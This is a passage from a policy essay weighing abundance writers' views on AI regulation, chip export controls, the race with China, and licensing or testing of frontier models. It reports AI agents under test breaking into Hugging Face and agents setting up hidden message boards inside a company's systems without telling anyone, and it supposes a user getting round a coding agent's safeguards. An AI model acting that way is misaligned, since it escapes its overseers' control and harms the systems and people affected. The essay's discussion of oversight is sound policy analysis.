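Most of this argument would hold even if China had no AI industry, since patients would still be worse off if a model that reads scans well arrived late. The delay would also make America lose ground to China, but only if Chinese developers kept advancing in the meantime.

Delay could also compound if each model helps engineers build the next, because a company that gets one model late would then get its successors late too. Rohit Krishnan, another outside commentator, raises this possibility in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published in his newsletter Strange Loop Canon. He also worries that rules are hard to remove once an agency exists to apply them. He argues that guardrails that looked like common sense create an apparatus that then expands, and cites financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the September 11 attacks.

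Chilson and Thierer add that approval regimes favor big companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive a late launch, while startups and university labs can't. Vice President JD Vance similarly suggested, in a 2025 speech recalled in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. The objection is strong against a rule that covers every model, but weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, because a company with the money to train a frontier model can also pay to test it.

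The claim that China will not wait has become more urgent as Chinese models have improved. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank outside the abundance movement, makes a version of it in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, which cites two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, as reasons for Americans to drop their "fashionable AI fears".

### What the same people say about chips

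You can tell little about a writer's view of chip exports from their dislike of AI rules at home. Chilson and Smith wanted officials to ask whether a proposed AI regulation would make American technology "the choice of countries and companies around the globe". Jensen Huang defends chip sales with much the same argument. But Chilson and Smith were proposing a test for AI regulation, which doesn't commit them to selling chips to China.

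Thierer told a House hearing that the export controls had made some impact but "do not solve the underlying problem", according to R Street Institute's *US must boost AI funding to vie with China*. He wanted more investment in research and in AI workers. His argument is a reason not to rely on the controls, but it doesn't support repealing them.

The Foundation for American Innovation, where Teles found the right wing of the abundance movement, has fellows who want tougher controls. Ball (2025) was a senior fellow there when he testified to a House subcommittee, though he spoke for himself. His testimony, *Export Control Loopholes*, concedes that chip controls could make the world's software developers less loyal to Nvidia and AMD, but it focuses on the machines that make chips. China makes all its advanced AI chips with an older type of lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML, and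 the Netherlands still lets some Chinese firms buy a version of it. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials mostly can't sell to Chinese chipmakers, while Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell them tools that do the same job. Ball called this "the worst of both worlds", because American companies lose the sales and China gets the equipment anyway. If diplomacy failed, he wanted Washington to consider extending its rules to foreign machines that contain American technology.

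Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group outside the abundance movement, applies the same principle at home and abroad. It opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to restrict chip exports, calling it protectionism "dressed up as national security" in *GAIN or Lose act?*. This is the most consistent position for someone who objects to paperwork itself, but someone mainly concerned with keeping the American lead over China has to compare how much each policy would reduce it.

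### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander made that comparison in 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He is an outside commentator who worries about hostile superintelligence and writes as a member of the AI safety movement, so he is not neutral.

He starts from the estimate that America has about ten times as much total compute as China, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years. He then looks at what safety advocates were asking for, using California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill that Ball had proposed as examples. All three concentrate on the largest developers, which would have to publish their safety policies and the rules they give their models, and would be forbidden to punish whistleblowers. They would also have to check whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help someone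 make a biological weapon, and tell the government if it could.

Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run tests of this kind. Alexander guesses that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo about $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expects training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People he asked at AI companies said staff, complexity and delay would add more to the bill than the tests, and suggested 1 percent of training costs for everything. He allows perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, which he expects to include outside audits and chips that report their location.

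If safety rules make training cost 2 percent more, a country that could have trained a model ten times bigger than its rival's can now train one about 9.8 times bigger (10 ÷ 1.02). Selling China advanced chips would cut the lead to about two times, a figure Alexander takes from the Institute for Progress's work on Blackwell exports. By his conversion of compute into time, the fall from ten to two would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Most of that loss hasn't happened, but the comparison shows that chip sales could reduce the lead more than safety rules could.

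Alexander also points out that some of the people most worried about safety rules have favored chip sales. His main example is David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Alexander adds that people who say a chip shortage only makes Chinese engineers more inventive should, by the same logic, welcome strict safety rules in America, because those rules would make compute scarcer there too.

He allows that regulation could cause the US to lose its lead. He thinks China is relying on applications, such as robots, factories and drones, where a slightly worse model in wide use could beat a better one that few people use. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 worries him for that reason. It requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Small organizations might never adopt AI as a result.

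Chilson and Smith also dislike the Colorado law, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson about how to design rules. They want regulation to target particular uses of AI, because they think a general-purpose model poses no risk to consumers until someone applies it. If Alexander is right about where China competes, rules on uses are the most likely to help China, while rules on a handful of model developers do very little to reduce the American lead.

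Alexander's figures cover only the cost of disclosure and testing, and none of the demands he lists would let officials stop a release. Chilson and Thierer were attacking a system in which a company must wait for permission. So his estimate of 1 to 2 percent doesn't answer them, and their history of the FDA isn't much of an objection to SB 53.

### Krishnan's reply

Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points. He mainly disputes the premise that safety work has a small cost that a company can separate from the rest of its work.

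His example is Facebook's legal department, which he estimates at about 2,000 people in a company of 80,000, or 2.5 percent. He argues that the lawyers slow the business by far more than 2.5 percent, because everyone else has to coordinate with them. He allows that Facebook presumably thinks they prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown. A safety test similarly takes up the time of engineers who would have been improving the model, and the prospect of more compliance work might put off some of the young researchers AI companies want to hire.

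This is a fair criticism, though Krishnan doesn't measure the effect at Facebook. Alexander had also multiplied the direct cost by ten after hearing about delay and complexity, so his estimate is less naive than the reply suggests. One of Krishnan's readers doubted the point about hiring. In his experience, most strong researchers want to build AI with some care, and many had chosen to work at Anthropic.

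Krishnan also doubts that China will be content to follow. It leads in electric cars and solar panels, and DeepSeek's founder has said he believes in superintelligence. Beijing has a record of moving money quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity, so its current lack of interest might not last.

To show how much depends on such assumptions, he listed five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how soon China catches up. He gave each four possible values, which makes 1,024 possible worlds. He had Anthropic's model Claude choose the probabilities and doesn't vouch for them. Safety rules do the most harm in the worlds where AI starts to improve itself, the race is close and the rules slow developers down. Even in those worlds, the same reader pointed out, a lead of a few months might not last, because a rival whose AI improves itself faster would overtake the leader.

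The disagreement is narrower than Krishnan's title implies. He thinks chip embargoes are "probably good", sees some use in whistleblower protection and in testing models before release, and says that most current proposals don't yet seem harmful. He mainly wants people to argue about particular rules instead of being for or against safety regulation in general.

### A month's delay

Alexander mostly counted the money that safety rules would cost, while Krishnan worried about lost time. Alexander's figures can be used to convert roughly between the two. If a tenfold lead in compute is worth one to two years, a 2 percent rise in costs sets a developer back by only three to six days. Stopping all development for a month would do as much harm as a 10 to 21 percent rise in costs. A rule that adds little to a developer's budget can therefore still do substantial harm to its lead if it delays engineers'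 work.

Suppose a law requires a 30-day test of each new model, and the company that made it can't develop anything further until the test ends. Each test would use up about 8 percent of a 12-month lead, or 25 percent of a 4-month lead. A company that makes two models a year would lose 60 days a year, so a 4-month lead would be gone after two years if Chinese developers lost no time themselves.

The result is very different if only the public release has to wait. Engineers start the next model on schedule, so the delay doesn't accumulate. Customers get each model 30 days later, and the company loses a month of revenue and user feedback. Its lead inside the laboratory hardly changes. Chinese companies that learn from American releases would also wait 30 days longer to study them.

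How a testing rule is written therefore matters more than how much it costs to follow. A rule could let a company keep training and let its own staff use the model while the testers work. This would be less safe, because some dangers, such as theft of the weights or a model that escapes its controls, arise before release. A rule against those dangers would have to cover work inside the laboratory, where delay would most hurt the American lead.

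### Delays that have happened

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives second-hand figures for how long government testing takes. The British AI Safety Institute has aimed to finish a round of testing in 30 days. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023. Baidu waited about six months to release its ERNIE Bot, but most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard.

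In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

The government caused Anthropic's interruption by ordering it on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Londoño (2026) wrote in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute on July 17, that the shutdown had gone on for weeks, so it lasted five weeks at most.

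The table compares these delays with leads of 12 and 4 months. The percentages show how much of the lead would have been lost if all development had stopped for the whole delay, which didn't happen in any of these cases.

| Delay | Length | Share of a 12-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | 14 days | 4% | 12% | Some training |
| British testing target | 30 days | 8% | 25% | Depends on the rule |
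| Anthropic's shutdown | Up to 35 days | Up to 10% | Up to 29% | Customers and foreign staff |
| Baidu's assessment | About 180 days | 49% | 148% | Public release |

OpenAI's pause is the best evidence of how much stopping training sets back a lab, but two weeks is too short to show up in comparisons between countries, because estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ by months. In older testimony, the Institute for Progress put DeepSeek about eight months behind. The pause does show that an accident can also delay training. If a test had caught the agents' behavior beforehand, OpenAI would have lost no more training time to a two-week delay than it lost to the pause.

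Baidu's long wait counts against the claim that China regulates nothing. But the wait delayed only public release, under rules that deal largely with political content, and didn't stop Baidu from training models. Abiri notes that before the rules took effect, Beijing had also softened them by dropping a plan to license all such services in advance. Chinese developers do face regulation, but Beijing seems to take care that it doesn't slow them too much.

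The Anthropic order held up a product and kept the company's foreign employees from using the models. Chilson and Thierer attacked it two days later in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*. They quoted a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had required a license to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide". Although this was formally an export license, it worked much like a developer license because Americans lost access too. They predicted that companies would release models more slowly if officials could withdraw them without notice or explanation, and they asked Congress for a law with clear standards.

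One of their readers observed that drug companies can at least plan around the FDA's approval process. Anthropic faced a government that could recall a product but had published no standard for approving one. Ball made a related complaint in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, where he imagined a country that went within weeks from almost no drug regulation to an indefinite ban. The Anthropic episode weakens the case for no rules, because a government without rules may still step in when a model alarms it, and companies can't prepare for that.

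### Who has used the race argument

Companies have an obvious interest in claiming that regulating them would help China. An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traced their use of this argument, based on a forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models before release. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group with funding from Meta ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and the group's chief executive used the same argument against state AI laws.

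OpenAI's advice on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, partly to justify looser copyright rules for training data. *Regulate or Compete?*, an earlier issue of the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, reported that a trade association for big technology companies made a similar argument against antitrust bills in 2021. Copyright and antitrust have little to do with whether a model is safe. When a company cites China against so many different rules, its warning is weak evidence of what any particular rule would do.

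That doesn't make the warning false, and companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies, as Nvidia and Anthropic have on chip exports. Transformer discloses in the article that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also supported two of the research bodies that seem to have influenced Biden's chip policy.

The article also questions whether China is in the race that Americans describe. China's main AI plan doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and the government hasn't gathered the country's compute into one project, which a serious attempt to build AGI would require. Losing a month matters less if the race has no finish line close ahead. Krishnan's warning that Beijing could change its mind is a reasonable reply, but it is a better argument for watching China closely than for giving up tests now.

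### Whether fewer safeguards bring more security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the countries are competing. He asks whether a country would become safer by dropping its safeguards to go faster, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says this would work only if going faster produced a lasting lead, oversight caused enough delay to matter, and the benefits of arriving first outweighed the dangers of arriving without safeguards.

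He doubts that leads last. He cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. Test scores are a poor measure of how many months ahead a country is, because they bunch together as models approach the top of a test. A short lead also gives both sides an argument, since it is worth less but a month's delay uses up a larger share of it.

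His evidence that oversight puts little burden on companies is weak. He cites a pilot of a federal risk-management framework, in which 67 percent of participating companies said it had streamlined their reviews, and a British scheme for testing financial products, whose participants raised 15 percent more money. But companies chose to take part in both, and neither made them wait for permission to release a product they had already finished. The examples show that some forms of oversight are a small burden, which Krishnan wouldn't deny.

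Abiri is more persuasive about security itself. A model that helps people make biological weapons endangers the country that built it, even if that country built it first. And if thieves copy a model's weights, a rival gets what years of chip controls were meant to deny it. Alexander makes the same point about SB 53, which requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights. Krishnan answers that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars. That is true, but Abiri notes that an intruder still stole details of OpenAI's internal work in 2023.

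Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos made the American lead more useful, because it gave companies time to fix their software. An immediate release would have brought in some revenue but lost much of the benefit of being first.

### How far the criticisms apply to abundance writers

Transformer's evidence concerns companies, investors and the groups they fund. It doesn't mention Chilson or the Abundance Institute, and a resemblance between his arguments and OpenAI's isn't evidence that any company directed him. A better test of his sincerity is whether he would keep his view if the rivalry with China ended. The argument he and Thierer base on the FDA would still apply, because it is mostly about what Americans lose when a useful product arrives late.

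The lobbying criticism applies even less to Noah Smith and the Institute for Progress. They cite the rivalry with China to defend chip export controls that cost Nvidia sales, although Anthropic and other companies also support those controls. Klein was skeptical of using the race to argue against rules well before most of these lobbying campaigns. Navigating AI Risks quotes him as writing that China "seems perfectly willing to cripple the development of general A.I." to get systems that serve the state.

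Abiri's criticism only partly applies to Chilson and Thierer. They accept voluntary testing and want people who defend computer systems to get early access to powerful models, so they don't think speed justifies every risk. But they do assume that mandatory oversight would take long enough to do serious harm. Their evidence comes from the FDA, which can delay a drug for years. That evidence supports their case against an FDA for AI, but it can't show that a 30-day test would make the United States lose its lead, especially if the company could keep working during the test.

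## Who supports licensing and testing, and on what grounds

Chilson and Thierer would keep testing voluntary. Several better-known abundance writers are more worried about AI. Noah Smith came closest to asking for a license in early 2026, when he compared AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own) to weapons. Ezra Klein favors government regulation. James Pethokoukis, whom Klein counts as an ally on the right, objects to the informal reviews that already delay some models. Rivalry with China plays a smaller part in these arguments than in those about chips.

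### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Smith made his comparison during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over who decides what a model may do. Anthropic had agreed to supply its model Claude for classified military work on two conditions. The military couldn't use it for mass surveillance of Americans in the United States, and Claude couldn't decide to kill without a human's authorization.

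The Defense Department objected to a private company setting any conditions, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential to national security*. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told Dario Amodei to provide a version of Claude that the military could use for any lawful purpose. If Amodei refused, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private production for national defense, or label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would require any company doing business with the government to prove it had stopped using Claude.

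The article called these threats contradictory, because Claude could hardly be both so dangerous that contractors had to drop it and so necessary that the government had to commandeer it. The department could have turned down the contract. The article predicted that AI companies would probably avoid military work and become more secretive. The fight also seemed unpopular, since only 28 percent of people who had voted for Trump in the last two elections supported the department's demands.

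The writer shares the fear that AI could turn on its makers, and complained that nobody has a plan for holding models accountable when they act independently, so this wasn't an argument against oversight. But people who favor AI regulation mostly want companies to disclose more or prevent disasters, while the Pentagon wanted a company to remove a safeguard. Dean Ball called the Pentagon's demands the strictest AI regulation any government was considering.

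The dispute exposes a risk in developer licensing that the article doesn't discuss. An official who can withhold a license until a model passes a safety test might also withhold it until the company drops a restriction the official dislikes. A law could reduce that risk by listing the only grounds for refusal.

### Smith's weapons argument

The government did apply the label, and gave the work to OpenAI. About a week later, when the government and Anthropic were talking again, Smith published *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* on Noahpinion. He disliked Hegseth's style and considers Amodei a friend, but he sided with the government on the underlying question because he thinks a state can't function without a monopoly on force.

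He reasons that if a private army could defeat the government, the government could no longer make laws or keep the public safe. He thinks this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with a working main gun. One nuclear bomb wouldn't defeat the US military, but its owner could destroy a city and the military couldn't stop him.

Amodei and others in the industry expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and Smith accepts this forecast. He argues that a company insisting on full control of such a system is in effect asking to keep a nuclear weapon, which no government will allow. If one company alone controlled an obedient superintelligence, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies each controlled one, they would rule as warlords. Smith concludes that AI companies must either try to overthrow the state or submit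 to it, and he recommends submitting.

Smith took much of this from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and is not connected with Derek Thompson's book. Ben Thompson also stressed that voters elect the president but not Amodei. Smith's version doesn't depend on democracy, because he expects any state to try to seize control of a weapon that could overpower it. His argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why governments will want power over AI companies than as a reason to think a particular use of that power is lawful or wise.

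Smith then considered what the companies' customers might do with AI. He argued that a chatbot could only teach or persuade people to do harm, but an agent can do the harm itself. He imagined an angry teenager who gets around the safeguards on a coding agent and tells it to design a deadly virus and find a lab to make it. Agents might also crash cars or turn industrial robots against people.

Smith asks why the law doesn't treat such agents like guns or tanks. One possible answer is that agents, like cars, promise large benefits. A driver can kill a crowd, but the economy would suffer badly if the government controlled cars as it controls guns. Smith suspects the real reason is that nobody has yet used an agent for a mass attack, just as people didn't appreciate how destructive airliners could be until September 11. He thinks an attack with agents is extremely likely, and complains that the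 public has them with "no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control". The only safeguards are the ones the companies build, and the companies admit that these can fail.

### What the comparison leaves open

Smith doesn't propose a rule, and his two arguments support different ones. His argument about the monopoly on force concerns who commands the developer, which a government could settle by nationalizing Anthropic, without testing any models. Because his argument about Eric concerns who may use an agent, it would support licensing users, as with gun permits, rather than developers or exporters.

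A developer license could still help if it required companies to make their models harder to misuse. Testers could check how easily someone can get around a model's safeguards and how much real help the model gives with making a virus. Smith's essay doesn't mention such testing, although it would address his main fear more directly than government control of the companies would.

The comparison with cars supports more regulation than Smith uses it to argue for. Governments let almost any adult drive, but they also license drivers, register vehicles and set safety standards for manufacturers, and these rules haven't ruined the economy. Still, a driving test can't detect a driver who wants to kill people, and a license for agents would have the same weakness. Monitoring might catch Eric, but it would require watching what millions of people ask their agents to do.

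One reader, who had thought about the problem for a year without finding a good answer, asked Smith for a rule that would stop Eric and still preserve the productivity gains. Ball had suggested private auditors, but the reader pointed out that financial auditors have had centuries to develop their methods and still sometimes fail, even though their job is much easier. The reader preferred to stop anyone from building an obedient superintelligence.

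By July 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, a bill that includes developer licensing. Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside commentator who writes a weekly AI newsletter, gave his first impression of it in *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports, including the risks of models that companies use only internally, and would create an emergency power to shut models down. The full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending.

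That would answer part of Smith's complaint, but it wouldn't stop Eric from downloading an open model and removing its safeguards at home. Mowshowitz argues that no law can let everyone publish any open model and also prevent catastrophes. A licensing law has to restrict some open models or accept that some dangerous ones will be released.

### Whether an AI agent is a weapon

Some of Smith's readers rejected the comparison. One argued in the comments at Noahpinion that AI is a general tool whose output can't kill anyone. The chips in a phone could control a weapon, the reader said, but nobody regulates phones as weapons, and people with enough money can still buy a plane that could destroy a building. Other objections were that governments mostly control the physical process of making a bomb rather than the knowledge of how to make one, and that the military could always cut the power to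 Amodei's data centers.

Someone replied in the same thread that an agent that can crash cars or blow up a gas plant on request is a weapon. Such an agent became more plausible in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the skill used to find a flaw in a gas plant's software can also help the plant's owner fix it. The public would therefore lose a great deal from a ban on private use of capable agents, whereas it loses very little from a ban on private tanks, which have few civilian uses.

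Whether AI counts as a weapon matters less than either side assumes. Civilian planes aren't weapons, yet pilots need licenses and regulators certify aircraft before airlines may fly them. The objection that AI isn't a weapon is a good reason not to ban private ownership of it, but it doesn't weaken the case for licensing or testing.

The point about physical processes is stronger. A reader who works in biomedical research asked who would make Eric's virus. Robots can't yet do it alone, so he would need a lab with human staff, and governments strictly control both such labs and the materials. Smith has conceded that he isn't an expert in biology and would lower his estimate of the danger if someone showed him that such a virus would always be very hard to make. If the lab is the main obstacle, stricter rules for labs might prevent more harm than rules for AI models, and would slow AI development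 less.

Smith answers that the obstacle may not last. He expects biology labs to become more automated, and he doubts that they will keep people involved when automation is faster and cheaper. Cyberattacks don't need a lab. So rules for labs could cover one of his fears for some years, but the others would need rules for agents or their users. One reader suggests that a second model should have to approve dangerous requests, much as a missile submarine needs two keys, and a tester could at least check for that.

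### How Smith's view changed

Smith's estimate of the danger from AI rose much faster than his views on policy developed. In 2023 he argued that language models wouldn't destroy humanity, because they could only talk to people. Early in 2026, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he explained that he had overlooked that code is also a language, and that a model able to write it can do things as well as describe them.

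In December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that the consequences of a godlike AI seemed at first glance impossible to know. That month, on Doom Debates, Liron Shapira's podcast about the risk of extinction from AI, he put that risk at 0.1 percent. He returned a few months later for the episode *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* and put the chance that AI would cause extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10 percent. He thought he would earlier have put the chance of collapse at about 1 percent.

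He still thought a superintelligence was unlikely to decide to kill everyone. He had come to expect AI to grow very powerful and do whatever people told it, which he compared to a genie. That frightened him more, because some people would give it terrible orders.

The 10 percent figure has a weak basis. Smith pressed several AI models with objections until they raised their estimates from 1.5 to 10 percent, then noticed that experts in a 2023 study had clustered around zero and around 10 percent. Estimates raised under his pressure aren't much of a check on his own view. But a far lower figure would still justify some precautions, since the harm would be so large.

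Smith called 10 percent high enough for "drastic action". When Shapira asked what that action should be, Smith said that choosing exact policies, such as a pause in AI development, was beyond him. He mainly wanted policymakers to take the threat more seriously. This helps explain why the weapons essay draws attention to the lack of a license but doesn't describe one.

Smith also argues that governments wait to act until a danger resembles something that has already happened, as when they monitored fertilizer sales after Timothy McVeigh's Oklahoma City bombing. He said that reports of agents going off track lowered his estimate of the danger, because small failures warn society before a large one. By that reasoning, the break-in at Hugging Face should have reassured him a little, provided governments learned from it.

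### Klein and Thompson

Klein had a similar theory. According to a digest of his interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (2023), he thought nothing much happens in policy until a crisis, when everything happens at once, so useful ideas need to be ready beforehand. He wanted the government to spend heavily on AI research, with a good part of the money going to safety and understanding how models work. More research doesn't require anyone to apply for permission, so it's an easy form of AI safety for an abundance writer to support.

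Ezra Klein made an argument more typical of abundance writers in March 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)*. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, suggested that the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence partly by laying people off. Klein answered that the government first had to decide what it wanted AI to do. He also said that alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the goals people intend, is a constant question for near-term systems, not just a future superintelligence.

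Klein expected AI to produce so much more of some things that it would create bottlenecks elsewhere. If AI finds many more promising drugs, for example, the country will need far more capacity to test them. Klein was talking about drugs, but the same approach could apply to AI models. If models arrive faster than officials can examine them, the government can hire more testers instead of dropping the tests or letting a queue build up. Chilson and Thierer's complaints about the FDA would then be partly an argument for a better agency.

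Derek Thompson's work on vaccines suggests how such an agency might operate. Klein told Cowen that Thompson had written the part of *Abundance* about Operation Warp Speed, the government's program to speed up Covid vaccines. Officials there acted as what Thompson called a "bottleneck detective", looking for shortages of things like vials before the shortages delayed the rollout. An AI testing agency could similarly make sure it had enough secure computers and qualified staff before a model arrived. But this comparison is about running a testing program well, and it doesn't commit Thompson to making AI companies take part in one.

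### After the break-ins

Klein's concern became more urgent in August 2026, when he interviewed Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for the episode *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (CSET, 2026). In a passage quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), Klein said that the agents had set up message boards inside a company's systems without asking the humans there whether they wanted them. Toner added that the agents hadn't even told anyone.

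Klein wants rules because physical infrastructure now runs on software, so people depend on AI to act reliably within it, and "right now, the AIs are not acting reliably". That quotation comes from The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, whose author agrees with Klein on this point but disagrees with him about nearly everything else. *The Left Is Right About AI* describes Klein as helping to spread the view that AI calls for government regulation.

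His worry supports oversight of how companies test and use AI internally more than it supports checks at release. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late, and a developer license that applied only to release would do little about this danger. The FRONTIER Act's reports on internal use fit the problem better, as would inspections of the systems that companies build to contain their agents.

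Yglesias returned to the subject on September 14, just after Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned because he thought AI that improves itself might cause human extinction. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) admitted that he hadn't at first thought much of the news, because he had followed the issue for so long. He had hosted a podcast in March 2021 in which the journalist Kelsey Piper made the case for caring about AI safety. He offered two plans against rogue AI, one simple and one not. In explaining how he came to the subject, Yglesias writes about extinction and doesn't appeal to the race with China.

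The pace of AI development also matters to the Institute for Progress. Tim Fist, who has worked on AI policy there, wrote a guest post with Saif Khan for Smith's newsletter that August. Judging by its title in Noahpinion's *Archive* (2026), the post is about whether to "pace" AI self-improvement. The institute's case for chip controls is compatible with either answer, because American companies could use a larger lead over China to spend more time on tests or to move further ahead.

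By September 18, Smith (2026) described AI risk as a national issue in *Roundup #88*. He wrote that AI companies and researchers generally think the technology could do great harm unless they develop it more slowly and deliberately. He listed five groups that oppose a slowdown, including investors and the Trump administration, which worries that slower AI development would also slow economic growth. Someone can want to deny China compute, as Smith does, without wanting American companies to develop AI as fast as possible.

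### The case against review before release

By the summer of 2026, the government was already deciding who could use some frontier models, even though there was no licensing law. Willison (2026) quotes Ball, who complained in June that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve the hundred or so companies that officials approve. That month Ball joined OpenAI, which has a direct interest in selling its models widely.

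Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the same practice in July. In an essay excerpted in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, he objected that an informal national-security review can delay a model with little public explanation. A rich company can survive the delay, but a startup with an open model may not. He wanted narrower rules covering models in government systems, sensitive data and what big American platforms distribute.

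He says openly that his case depends on very advanced AI not being close, and he cites a survey in which five out of six AI technologists thought it wasn't. If it isn't, he argues, the government can treat AI companies more like other companies. That would reassure someone who mainly fears a superintelligence, but not Smith, who fears an obedient agent only somewhat better than the ones people already have.

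Pethokoukis dislikes the review in large part because it is secret. A law with published standards and a deadline would address that objection, and might leave startups better off than they are now.

Ben Thompson's objection is harder to resolve by improving the law. On September 14 he wrote that he found the very idea of a national or global "regulatory regime on intelligence" so unpleasant that he would rather take his chances. He thought living freely mattered a lot, as well as surviving. Reece (2026), a programmer who quoted the passage on his blog, wasn't sure he agreed with all of its implications.

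Smith had adopted Ben Thompson's argument about state power six months earlier, but Thompson himself rejected the licensing rules. The two positions can be consistent, because a person can believe that no company should dictate terms to the military and still not want officials to decide which models the public may use. Smith's first argument therefore gives licensing little support.

### What rivalry with China adds

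China appears in several of these arguments, but each writer uses it differently.

| Writer | Date | Position on rules at home | Main reason | Role of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer in The Argument | February 2026 | Against forcing Anthropic to drop its limits | Abuse of power, and less trust between companies and government | Shows that the security claim was a pretext |
| Smith in Noahpinion | Early 2026 | Complains that no license or monitoring exists, but proposes no rule | Monopoly on force, and terrorism | Almost none |
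| Pethokoukis, quoted in Instapundit | July 2026 | Against informal review, for targeted rules | Competition and openness | A reason not to obstruct American open models |
| Klein, quoted in The American Conservative | 2026 | For government regulation | Agents act unreliably | An excuse that overrides safety, in his 2023 view |
| Yglesias | September 2026 | Offers plans against rogue AI | Risk of extinction | None in his account of his concern |

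The Argument's writer tested the Pentagon's sincerity by comparing the government's treatment of Chinese AI with its treatment of an American company. The Chinese company Moonshot offers an agent, Kimi Claw, that reports to servers in China, and some Chinese models learned directly by imitating Claude. The government had taken some steps to keep Chinese models off its own devices but hadn't declared them a supply chain risk. But it had threatened the American company with that designation, which it normally uses against suspected foreign spyware.

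Klein's criticism in 2023 was broader. According to the digest of his podcast interview, companies are racing each other and so are countries, and the warning that the other side will get ahead is a "trump card" that defeats any safety concern. Pethokoukis makes a milder version of that argument. He thinks people have misread the economics of cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and he quotes Ben Thompson's view that American companies charge so much mainly because they are short of compute. But he wants Washington to stop hindering advanced American models, especially open ones, so his concern about competition makes him less inclined to support review.

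One of Smith's readers cited China to argue for government power over companies. This reader expected China to invade Taiwan in 2027 or 2028, and reasoned that the military needed to start experimenting with AI weapons immediately. Another refused to let a hypothetical war justify overriding constitutional rights. They disagreed about whether the military could override Anthropic's limits, which is a separate question from whether the government should test models for the public.

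In his essay, Smith mentions the Chinese Communist Party only as one of the governments that AI companies might come to dominate. In his other writing that winter, China was a reason for his pessimism, because he doubted that labs there or elsewhere would keep humans involved once full automation made them more competitive. He supports chip controls to deter a war, and worries about AI agents because of people like Eric. The two views are consistent if AI is a weapon, since governments restrict both weapons exports and domestic ownership.

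China also limits what an American license could achieve, which neither Smith nor Pethokoukis discusses. Suppose a license kept a dangerous model from the public. If Chinese companies published an open model of similar ability six months later, Eric could download that one. The government would have gained six months in which it could secure labs and fix software. Anyone who wants to license models for safety therefore has a reason to care about the model gap, even if they don't care about winning a race. If chip controls lengthen that gap, they also make the license useful for longer.

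## Whether racing makes an agreement with China harder

A license requirement that kept a dangerous American model off the market would protect people for longer if Chinese companies also had to hold back similar models, which would take an agreement with Beijing. Ezra Klein's doubts about the AI race suggest that racing makes such an agreement harder to reach. Noah Smith thinks China is more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead.

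### Klein's doubts and Smith's lead

In his 2025 conversation with Jordan Schneider on ChinaTalk, Klein asked whether the "race dynamic" between the United States and China was beneficial. He said both countries seemed willing to disregard other concerns to beat each other to usable AGI, and that this should trouble anyone who worries about AI safety. He said he still worried about AI safety, though admitting it had become "somewhat gauche".

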